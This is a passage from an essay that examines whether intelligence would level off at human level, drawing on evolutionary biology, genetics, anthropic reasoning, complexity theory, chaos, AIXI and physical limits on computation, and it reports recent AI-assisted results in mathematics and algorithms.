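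Yudkowsky's other argument is about how evolution divides the body's energy between the brain and other uses, such as the immune system. Selection favours whichever use adds more surviving offspring. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink and the body would use the energy elsewhere. In the human line the brain grew instead, so improvements in its organisation must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky admits that this is almost no evidence about how much ability a larger brain adds if its organisation stays the same.

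Years are a poor measure of how much selection acted on brains, though. The more our ancestors relied on intelligence to survive, the more selection would have acted on their brains and the less on their teeth or skin. If selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, the last 1.8 million years could contain far more of it than the 3.2 million before them, and a given amount of selection could have been producing smaller and smaller gains in intelligence all along.

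Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics. A new mutation that raises its carriers' average number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. With a 3 per cent advantage and 500,000 people, the chance is 6 per cent and the time 875 generations. With a 0.1 per cent advantage, the chance is 0.2 per cent and the time about 26,000 generations, or some 650,000 years. If improvements to the brain had come to give almost no reproductive advantage, they would therefore have almost stopped spreading through the population.

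But the formula is about advantages in reproduction, not in thinking. Someone only slightly cleverer than their neighbours may win most disputes and have many more children. Yudkowsky concedes this for competition over mates, but it seems to apply just as well to war, trade and politics, where doing better than others also matters more than meeting any absolute standard. The record is therefore good evidence against a steep rise in difficulty between ape and human, but much weaker evidence that returns stayed constant.

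He also argues that, if returns had fallen sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with us. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives a reason to expect no rivals whether or not returns had fallen sharply. The first species to reach human level may take over the way of life that rewards intelligence and drive its competitors extinct, as Shulman and Bostrom think happened to the other members of the human family.

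### What people learn from one another

Many anthropologists attribute much of the gap between apes and people to culture, not all of it to brains as in the comparison so far. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich argues that people live by skills that no one could work out alone. One of his examples is Robert Burke and William Wills, explorers who died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people found plenty to eat. They had copied the local habit of eating nardoo, a fern, but apparently not the preparation that makes it safe.

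In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but much better on social tasks such as learning a solution from someone else. The experiment shows that a talent for learning from others appears early. Adults may have other advantages too, since people's reasoning improves for many years after the age tested.

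If culture produced much of humans' advantage over apes, comparing the two could mislead us about how much better brains would add. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses once, with an enormous gain that a still better brain could not repeat. Progress would then appear to level off at human intelligence because the largest gain came just before that point.

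Yudkowsky replies that people may have barely crossed the threshold, since they can describe a skill to each other but cannot copy it directly from one brain to another. The move from no shared knowledge to a little might still matter more than the move from a little to nearly all. But if only the threshold counted, it is hard to see why the printing press made so much difference to a species that could already write. He also doubts that culture works without the right brain, and expects that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly would still never understand linear algebra. That is a reasonable guess. Culture makes it harder to infer from human achievements how much a better brain adds, but it gives no reason to think that improving the brain further becomes harder at human level.

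Selection was also not improving people's ability to do science or engineering, except as a by-product. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, note that there has been little selection specifically for mathematics and literacy. They would not be surprised if fairly minor changes to the brain greatly improved both, perhaps while worsening smell or the ability to navigate by landmarks.

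Yudkowsky makes a similar point with chess. The program Deep Rybka 3, running on a computer that performed 2.8 billion operations a second, played far better than the former world champion Garry Kasparov. A crude estimate for the human brain is 10^16 operations a second, more than three million times as many. Yudkowsky thinks Kasparov could use much of his brain's power for chess, but not all of it, because selection had not shaped his brain for the game. He expects scientists to use their brains less efficiently on science than Kasparov did on chess, though more efficiently than people do when they multiply large numbers. Chess is an unusually tidy problem, so the ratio doesn't apply to science. But even if selection had improved our ancestors' everyday skills as far as possible, it could have left a lot of room for improvement in science.

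### The timing of civilisation

Nick Bostrom has argued that humans probably have little more than the minimum intelligence that a civilisation requires. In *Superintelligence* (2014), as reproduced on organism.earth, he calls us "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The argument depends on culture changing faster than intelligence evolves. If intelligence in a lineage rises slowly over millions of years, then once it passes the minimum needed for civilisation, culture begins to change the species' way of life within centuries, long before selection can add much more intelligence.

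The first computers came about 12,000 years, or fewer than 500 generations, after the first farmers. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 875 generations to spread through half a million people, so the engineers who built those computers had much the same brains as the first farmers.

For a related reason, Chalmers doubts that people are near the upper limit of intelligence. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached that limit. Together, the two arguments suggest that it would be a strange coincidence if human level were the limit, because the least intelligence that can start a civilisation has no obvious connection to the most that biology allows.

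Both arguments are more persuasive if intelligence was still rising when civilisation began. Brain size was not rising by then. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, held brains within the modern range of sizes, and Neanderthals, a closely related species, may have had larger brains than people do now. But Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz reported in 2018 that the brain's shape kept changing, becoming rounder and reaching its present form between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether this change made people more intelligent.

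Human brains may even have shrunk recently. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and found a decrease that began about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in large societies could rely more on what others knew and so needed smaller brains. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no decrease at any time since our species appeared. More than half of the skulls were from the last hundred years, and only 23 covered the period of the supposed change. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, China, Mali and Algeria. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that other collections of skulls also show a reduction within the last 10,000 years. They may be right, but 23 skulls from such scattered places are not enough to date a worldwide change to a particular millennium.

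Neither side claims that brains have grown, and a long period without growth needs some explanation. Yudkowsky accepts that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in recent evolutionary history. He also points out that brains can shrink without intelligence falling, because a better-organised brain can do the same work with less tissue. But shrinkage would mean that either extra thinking or extra brain tissue had become much less valuable than before.

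A long halt in brain growth also explains most of the apparent coincidence in Chalmers's remark. Natural selection enlarges brains until further growth would no longer increase the number of surviving children, and brains then stay that size while conditions remain the same. A species observed at a random time is quite likely to be in this stable state. But this state is not an upper limit on intelligence, so the skulls do not show that greater intelligence was impossible.

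The halt is a bigger problem for the timing argument. If people had brains of modern size 300,000 years ago, and intelligence depended mostly on size, they had roughly modern intelligence for more than 11,000 generations before they started farming. Civilisation may have needed changes in the brain's organisation that don't show in skulls, or something besides intelligence. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the climate of the last ice age was too dry and changeable for farming, and that the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. After the ice age ended, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years. A change in climate explains this better than separate genetic changes in each place would. If climate was the cause, people had probably been clever enough for civilisation for a long time,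 and nobody knows by how much they exceeded the minimum. Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't show that human level is the minimum needed for civilisation, though it is still a good reason to doubt that human level is a maximum.

### Why evolution may have left a gain untaken

Anyone who thinks that brains could be better has to explain why selection did not already improve them. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) apply this test to drugs and other interventions meant to enhance people. They ask why people have not already evolved each proposed improvement, and accept three kinds of answer: the trade-offs have changed, selection did not favor what we want, or evolution could not reach the design.

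Trade-offs change when resources or demands change. Food is now plentiful and surgeons can deliver babies with large heads, so two of the old disadvantages of a larger brain matter less. The trade-off in having a long childhood depends on death rates. In a 2001 paper that Econlib (2005) quotes, the economist Arthur Robson tried to explain why human intelligence and lifespan increased together. Raising a slow-growing child takes a lot of resources, and it is worthwhile only if the child survives long enough as a productive adult. Robson argued that if our ancestors had died at the rate chimpanzees do, hunter-gatherers could never have recovered the resources they put into their children. Shulman and Bostrom note that a deadly environment also makes learning less valuable, because the learner has less time to use it. On this account, further intelligence may have brought no net benefit simply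 because too many people died young.

The demands on people have also changed. A hunter-gatherer who concentrated on one thing for hours might not have noticed a predator, but an office worker often needs to concentrate that way. Bostrom and Sandberg expect such cases to offer some of the easier improvements, because they require only a small adjustment to an existing system rather than a new design.

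Selection also favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which is often not what people want from intelligence. Yudkowsky mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many of his contemporaries thought the cleverest person alive. Von Neumann had one child, and his theorems had no effect on how common his genes became.

Finally, natural selection may be unable to reach some good designs because each small step towards them has to be useful. Freely rotating wheels are efficient, but they have evolved only a handful of times, including once in a molecule that cells use to store energy. A half-formed wheel on an animal's leg would be useless. Improvements that depend on each other are also slow to evolve. If a gene variant is useful only to people who already carry another one, selection cannot favour it until the other is common. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution keeps producing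 mutations that have always been fatal, and that much of its selection goes into contests such as the one between parasites and immune systems.

Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this last kind of answer, since evolution has often achieved with simple means what engineers cannot do. They were also writing about changes to human bodies, but all three answers are more convincing for machines. A machine has no childhood to survive, and its developers choose what to improve and can abandon a design for a completely different one. These differences don't show that the next improvement will be easy, but they make evolution's failure to produce a cleverer animal poor evidence about what engineers can build.

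### Mutation load and differences between people

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Katja Grace, 2015) argues that differences in ability among people are not good evidence that AI will cross the human range quickly. The argument she rejects is that all human brains have nearly the same design, yet some people are far better at mathematics than others, so small changes to a design can bring large gains. Grace points out that the cleverest people may not have a better design than anyone else, only fewer faults in it.

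She compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. If one of them is slow because of a broken fuel tank, a mechanic might fix it in an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. An inventor whose first car reaches the same low speed could be two centuries away from a rocket car.

In people, the faults could be harmful mutations. Every child is born with several dozen new mutations, and the slightly harmful ones can last for many generations before selection removes them. The burden of those that remain is called mutation load. Suppose that 10,000 genes affect the brain, that mutation breaks one in 100,000 copies of each gene every generation, and that each broken copy reduces its carrier's surviving offspring by 1 per cent. Broken copies become more common until selection removes them as fast as mutation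 adds them, which happens when one copy in a thousand is broken (0.00001/0.01). Since people have two copies of each gene, the average person carries 20 broken ones. By chance, about 2 per cent of people carry 11 or fewer, and another 2 per cent carry 30 or more.

Such a population would always vary in ability, and the calculation gives the same range whether improving a brain with no broken genes would be easy or impossible. Grace therefore thinks that we can learn little about the difficulty of design from the range of human ability. Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person has the same weakness.

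Her argument depends on how much of the variation comes from harmful mutations. In 2023, Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues linked rare damaging variants in eight genes to lower test scores among adults in the UK Biobank, a large health study. But such rare variants explain only a small part of the differences between people. Thousands of common variants, each with a tiny effect, explain more, and some of these may be harmless. Grace accepts that knowing more about the sources of variation could support a stronger conclusion. AI developers are in the inventor's position, because their best system is already the best design they have, and they have no better one to restore it to.

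### How far existing variants could go

Differences between people may be better evidence about whether brains could be better than about how hard machines are to improve. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu, who later co-founded a company that tests embryos, estimated that a person with the favourable version of every gene variant that affects intelligence might be about 100 standard deviations above average, or more than 1,000 IQ points.

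The estimate comes from statistics. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and that a person has an even chance of getting the favourable version of each. The average person then has 5,000 favourable versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 would have 5,000 more than average, or 100 standard deviations. Nobody has ever come close, because getting all 10,000 is as unlikely as tossing 10,000 heads in a row.

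Animal breeding gives the idea some support. In a study published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from 1957, 1978 and 2005 breeding lines on the same feed. At eight weeks, the birds weighed an average of about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms, respectively. Breeders had increased the birds' weight far beyond the original range, mostly by combining genetic variants that already existed. But fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, which suggests that the favourable variants also had harmful effects.

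The objections to Hsu's number are serious. He assumed that the effects of 10,000 variants add up. Geneticists have checked this only within the normal range, where people differ from the average by a few hundred variants, and a brain with all 10,000 might not work at all. If genes account for only half of the variation in scores, the same calculation gives 71 standard deviations, not 100. Many of the measured effects are also partly due to upbringing. When researchers compare siblings, the association between gene variants and years of schooling falls by about half. An IQ of 1,000 also has no meaning on a scale that only ranks people, and Hsu himself doubted that scores mean anything in that range.

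Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing among embryos with the genetic predictors of the time would raise a child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points. This is far less than Hsu's figure, which should not be taken as a forecast. But a much weaker claim would be enough to show that human genes had not reached their limit, namely that combining existing variants could produce even a few people well beyond the most able alive today. That seems likely, given the number of variants involved, but nobody has shown it.

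Ancient DNA can show more directly whether selection was still at work. Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues studied the genomes of 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years, together with those of 6,510 living people. In a preprint posted in 2024, they looked for variants that became steadily more or less common over time and found 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably acted. They also found that variants associated today with higher intelligence test scores, higher household income and more years of schooling had, on the whole, become more common. If selection did favour intelligence, then intelligence was still rising while brains were not growing.

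That assumption is far from certain. Nobody took tests or went to school for most of those 14,000 years, and Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear which traits were useful at the time. The same variants might have spread because they improved health or changed behaviour in some other way. Small errors in the modern data can also add up over thousands of variants. Geneticists once thought they had strong evidence that selection had made northern Europeans taller, but in 2019 two teams showed that much of that evidence came from differences in ancestry that earlier studies had failed to correct for. For much the same reason, such genetic scores cannot show which of two populations is more intelligent.

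Selection also doesn't always go in one direction. Augustine Kong and colleagues found in 2017 that variants associated with more schooling became slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because their carriers had fewer children. The change was about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. Together, the genetic studies fit better with a trait that selection pushes up or down as conditions change than with one that has reached a ceiling.

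### Why our existence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom point out that we can't infer that human-level intelligence is not very hard to produce just because evolution, a blind process, produced it. Whether intelligent life evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10^1000 of them, everyone who asks how hard it is to produce lives on a planet where it did evolve, so they would see the same success in either case.

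How much this matters depends on an unsettled problem in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss that creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers who exist. Someone who wakes up without seeing the room number should then think heads and tails equally likely, since there would be observers in either case. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

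The Self-Indication Assumption, when applied to planets, strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more observers like us. It does so almost regardless of the biological evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will find this objectionable. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so one has to look at the details of evolutionary history.

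Some of those details are reassuring. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved good memories and tool use independently of us. Our existence didn't require these abilities to evolve more than once, so they are probably not extremely hard to evolve from that starting point. But all these animals inherited their nerve cells from the same ancestor, and those cells may have evolved only by great luck. Their kinds of brain may also be unable to evolve human-level intelligence.

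The timing of evolution also gives evidence about how many "hard steps" it involved, meaning changes that would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. Suppose many people each have one hour to pick several locks, and every lock takes much longer than an hour on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, whether it normally takes ten hours or a million years, and will have about as much time left over. Shulman and Bostrom apply this reasoning to evolution. Life on Earth has used about 80 per cent of its habitable time. If there were seven hard steps, a planet that completed them all would have a 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent, chance of doing so this early. With hundreds of hard steps, the chance would be practically zero.

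The same model allows at most one hard step since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split. Hard steps should be spread over the whole history of the Earth, and six million years is only about a thousandth of it. If the last of seven hard steps made us human, the chance that any of the other six also fell within this period would be less than 1 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks the period was too short for even one. He seems right if the step had to start from an ape's brain, because apes had existed for only a small fraction of the time that a hard step would normally take.

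So the selection effect probably does not hide an enormous difficulty between ape and human, though it may hide one much earlier, such as the origin of complex cells. A step that was hard for evolution also need not be hard for engineers, who can easily build wheels. Observers had to reach human level to ask the question, but they did not have to exceed it, so the selection effect cannot explain why nothing more intelligent evolved. Evolution has had only a few hundred thousand years since people reached their present brain size, and for much of that time greater intelligence may not have increased reproductive success.

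## What computation and physics allow beyond human level

Most of the limits on brains and on natural selection don't apply to machines, but other limits apply to any mind. Some problems take more steps than any computer could complete, some events are unpredictable, and physics restricts how much computing a given amount of energy can do. These limits could cause a plateau near human level only if they begin to matter there.

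### Hard problems

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has to visit every city on a list once and return home by the shortest route. With ten cities there are 181,440 round trips, and a computer that checks a billion a second gets through them almost instantly. With 20 cities it needs nearly two years, and with 25 about ten million years. Better methods skip most of the routes, but the fastest known method that finds the shortest route for any set of distances between cities still does roughly twice as much work for each extra city. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

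Computer scientists call this problem NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a route claimed to be shorter than 1,000 kilometres. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for all of NP. "Fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. According to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), most researchers suspect that no such method exists, but no one has proved it despite decades of work.

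Some writers have concluded that much greater intelligence would be nearly worthless. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, sets out their argument. Most of what an intelligent agent has to do is hard in this technical sense, and nobody can solve hard problems except at small sizes. The best mind can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and the slightly larger rewards it gets never add up to much. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks every premise is doubtful or false.

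One of his replies is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and most real problems are easier. Programs have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. A planning program solved a logic puzzle with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, because puzzles from real planning tasks have a structure it can exploit.

An approximate answer is also usually good enough. By 2007, programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. The program AlphaFold 2 has accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins without simulating every step of the folding. Naam, a technology writer whose essays Gwern criticises, had earlier used protein folding as an example of a problem too complex for computers.

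Gwern also argues that small advantages can decide contests. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had an Elo rating of 3358, and the highest rating Magnus Carlsen had reached was 2882. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one, so Komodo should have taken about 94 per cent of the points against Carlsen at his best. If no game were drawn, it would have won 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This is a good reply to the claim that extra ability is worthless, at least in competition. But whether intelligence plateaus depends on how hard the extra ability is to get, and the chess example does not show that it is easy.

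These replies do not answer the whole argument, because some problems have no structure to exploit and a nearly correct answer to them is useless. Cryptographers try to make breaking a cipher a problem of this kind. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and a machine that guesses a million times faster than another can search only for keys about 20 bits longer in the same time. In the discussion below the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI*, one participant expects that even a superintelligence could not break some ciphers, but doubts that this would protect anyone, since an attacker can bypass a cipher. Gwern gives the example of the US National Security Agency, which has intercepted computers in the mail and stolen keys.

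Extra ability also helps little on a task where existing solutions are nearly perfect. Even a perfect planner could shorten the world tour by at most 0.0474 per cent. But neither limit is near human level. Neither people nor data centres can break a strong cipher, and no person could plan a tour of nearly two million places by hand.

Naam's argument about designing minds is closer to the plateau claim because it concerns effort. He supposes that the difficulty of building a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then, for the same relative effort, build one only 1.41 times as intelligent as the team, or about 71 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the machine could copy itself, and that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing. In any case, under a square law, a mind twice as intelligent is four times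 as hard to build, at human level and at every other level.

Naam also considers the possibility that difficulty rises exponentially. Suppose that each extra unit of ability doubles the total effort. Going from 10 to 20 units then takes about a thousand times as much effort as going from 5 to 10, and going from 20 to 40 takes about a million times as much as going from 10 to 20. This is the slow case that Kurzweil described, and here too difficulty rises smoothly past human level.

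### A change in the theory

Two announcements in October 2026 cast doubt on the exponential time hypothesis, on which researchers had based hundreds of results about hard problems over about 25 years. According to the hypothesis, the work needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is an NP-hard problem that asks whether some choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found an algorithm for 3-SAT whose work grows slightly more slowly than exponentially.

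Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the hypothesis as refuted. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the two results only as claims. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported in late October that the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis were helping organise an independent review.

Even if the algorithms are correct, they make little practical difference. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old results still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, if one accepts a more modest hypothesis from 1990. One of these results concerns the travelling salesman problem on a flat map, which remains hard even with the new algorithms. The exponent in its running time grows only with the square root of the number of cities, so doubling the exponent takes four times as many cities.

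Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before the new 3-SAT algorithm beats the best existing ones. A problem with as many conditions as variables would need about 2^33,858 conditions, which his improvements reduced to 2^420. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin wrote the preprint with Anthropic's Claude models, but a separate note by Tulsyan gives the same figure for the original algorithm. Even if a belief about the limits of computing is false, therefore, people may still be unable to solve larger problems. This supports Gwern's view that such theorems reveal little about what an agent can do.

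### Returns to computing power

How much ability extra computing brings in practice is a matter for measurement. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. They found that ten times as much computing went with:

- 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go
- three-day weather forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate
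- 6.7 more points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the match between predicted and real protein shapes
- a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of BP's oil wells that were successful, though this share otherwise fell by 14 points a year as the easier wells ran out

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power has to grow exponentially to bring linear gains. How bad this is depends on the scale used to measure performance. Elo points are logarithms of odds, so in chess a tenfold increase in computing multiplies the expected odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Measured in odds, ability rises as computing to the power 0.6, a mild case of ordinary diminishing returns in which each doubling of the odds takes about 3.1 times as much computing. Changing the scale doesn't help in the same way with weather forecasts, because people care about the error in degrees, which cannot fall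 below zero.

The chess records run from a novice-level program of 1957 to programs far above any person, and one straight line accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. A sharp bend at human level would have made the fit noticeably worse. A smaller bend could be hidden, partly because the source of the ratings changes near that level. Up to 2006 the ratings come mostly from games against people, and after that from games between computers, which by then played better than people.

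Some of the gains attributed to computing may also come from better algorithms, because both improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues attribute only the remaining 12 per cent of the variation to other causes, such as algorithms. Yet they cite a test indicating that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, so algorithms must have mattered much more than the 12 per cent figure suggests. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in almost every realistic field, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

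### Doubling a computer and doubling a brain

Brains might make better use of extra capacity than chess programs do. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, an article for the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2015) roughly estimated that doubling a chess program's hardware adds 30 to 60 Elo points, while doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. The figures of Thompson and colleagues imply a slightly larger gain for chess programs, 73 points per doubling.

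Grace's calculation starts from the differences between people. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10 per cent, so a brain of twice the average size is about seven standard deviations above average on a logarithmic scale. She took the correlation between brain size and intelligence to be about 1/3, so the expected gain in intelligence is a little over two standard deviations, which she rounded to two. If half of that gain carries over to chess, where a standard deviation is about 300 Elo points, the player gains 300 points.

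Newer estimates of the correlation are lower. In 2022 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 86 studies and concluded that most reasonable estimates are in the mid-0.20s. In 2019 Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 among more than 13,000 British adults, after allowing for height, sex and other differences. The link between intelligence and chess is also weaker than Grace assumed. A 2016 review by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found correlations of about 0.24 between chess skill and several mental abilities. Most of their data came from people who already played chess, so the link may be stronger in the general population.

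| Correlation of brain size with test scores | Gain in test scores from a doubled brain | Elo gain if half carries over to chess | Elo gain if 0.24 carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (Grace) | 2.4 standard deviations | 360 | 170 |
| 0.25 (2022 review) | 1.8 | 270 | 130 |
| 0.19 (2019 study) | 1.4 | 210 | 100 |

With the newer figures for both links, doubling the brain adds 100 to 130 points, not much more than the 73 from doubling the hardware. This removes most of the large advantage that Grace found for brains.

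Even the lower figures may be too high, because a correlation among people does not show what would happen if someone enlarged a brain and changed nothing else. Good childhood nutrition or a low mutation load could each enlarge the brain and raise test scores, in which case part of the correlation would not be due to brain size itself. The calculation also extends a pattern among ordinary people to a brain seven standard deviations above average, larger than almost any researchers have measured. On the other hand, natural selection could redesign a brain as it grew, whereas Grace's hardware figure assumes the program stays the same.

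Grace herself put little weight on the comparison, and offered it as one reason why AI modelled on human thinking might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Neither line bends at human level, so her figures don't imply a plateau, but they are too uncertain to rule one out.

### Chaos

More intelligence does not help much with predicting a chaotic system, one in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast starts at 0.1 degrees and doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 3.2 degrees. That takes five doublings, or ten days. With instruments twice as good, the error starts at 0.05 degrees and the forecast lasts 12 days. In general, an error that starts at *e* and doubles every *T* days takes *T* log₂(*E*/*e*) days to reach a limit *E*. Halving *e* adds *T* days, however small *e* already was. Instruments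 a thousand times better would extend the ten-day forecast only to about 30 days.

Real weather may be even less predictable. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in whole storms. As measurements improve, the remaining errors are in ever smaller features, so each halving of the error extends the forecast by less than the one before. There could then be a limit to how far ahead a day's weather can be forecast, however good the instruments.

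Measurement error limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, but that limit is above human level. Computer forecasts overtook unaided human judgement long ago, and in recent decades their useful range has grown by roughly one day per decade. A more intelligent forecaster could also make better use of the same measurements, until the measurements themselves became the main source of error.

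An agent doesn't need a long forecast if it can act frequently. Gwern cites a remark usually attributed to von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A pilot can't predict every gust an hour ahead but can correct the plane's course as each one arrives. In the example above, measuring again every two days keeps the error from exceeding 0.2 degrees. This works only where the agent can measure and intervene in time, which would be difficult in an economy or a war.

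When researchers can't predict a result, they have to run experiments, which take time. Genewein and colleagues list this among the fundamental limits on superintelligence. Suppose a project takes four years of thought and one year of waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people would still need just over a year. The limit matters even for machines only somewhat faster than people, because waiting takes up a larger share of the project as thinking speeds up. But the waiting slows the project without making the machine less able, and simulations could replace some experiments.

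### Whether people can already understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch has a different reason to doubt that any mind could be far above ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. His argument relies on the fact that a computer with a small set of basic operations and enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run. Deutsch holds that brains are universal in this sense too, and that people can create explanations of any kind, not just the kinds that helped their ancestors. If so, a superior mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can get more of both from machines.

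If Deutsch is right, a superintelligence would differ from people as a fast computer differs from a slow one, not as a person differs from a chimpanzee. Universality would then be a one-time threshold, like the one Yudkowsky considered for culture. But Deutsch's claim that people can create every possible explanation does not follow from the universality of computers, because a brain that can carry out any program step by step may still never think of the program it needs.

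Speed and memory also matter a great deal. In one second, a computer that does a trillion operations a second can run a program that would take a person nearly 32,000 years to work through by hand at one operation a second. Gwern imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to fill them. It could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist, and the understanding would be more in the notebooks than in the ant.

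Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists accepted an OpenAI model's solution to part of a famous problem about the equations of particle physics. They checked that a version in computer code stated the right problem, but wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic worked with Claude to prove the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and two organisations certified it after running several independent proof-checking programs. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

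Neither proof refutes Deutsch, because mathematicians often simplify long proofs later, and 16 years of reading is possible in principle. But a machine that did in a week what would take every living scientist a century would be far beyond human level by any practical standard, even if people could eventually follow all its work.

### The theoretical maximum

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, gives a precise upper bound on one definition of intelligence. It starts with the environments and weights that define the score. After each observation it updates the weights, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across all the environments consistent with what it has observed. It explores without being separately instructed to, because information that improves later decisions raises its expected reward. A specialised agent would do better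 in some environments, but no agent does better on the weighted average. AIXI's learning method also makes the fewest possible prediction errors on average, so there is a limit to how much even an ideal mind can learn from a given amount of data.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need the predictions of every possible program, and some programs run forever without producing an answer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which ones do. Engineers could restrict AIXI to short programs and stop each one after a fixed time, but every extra bit of length doubles the number of programs. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 bits, and a computer that tried 10^18 of them a second would need about 80,000 years. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that such brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for linear gains in intelligence,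 and that the more refined versions are still impractical.

They also note that AIXI cannot consider itself part of the world, because it plans only for worlds that a program could describe, and no program can describe AIXI. A recent extension of the theory addresses this limitation. AIXI shows what would reach the maximum score, but not how close a real machine could get to that score or how far below it people are.

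### Physical limits on computing

Physics sets limits on computation that we can compare with a brain. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. Bremermann's limit caps how fast a given mass can compute, and the Bekenstein bound caps how much information fits into a region of given size and energy. The speed of light limits how fast signals travel. The comparison below uses a 20-watt, 1.4-kilogram brain, a crude estimate of 10^16 operations a second, and a rough figure of 10^15 bits for its memory.

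| Limit | Maximum for something with the brain's power, mass or size | The brain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy to erase a bit | 7 × 10^21 erasures a second | 10^16 operations a second | about 700,000-fold |
| Speed of computing | 2 × 10^50 bits a second | 10^16 operations a second | about 10^34-fold |
| Information stored | 2 × 10^42 bits | 10^15 bits | about 10^27-fold |
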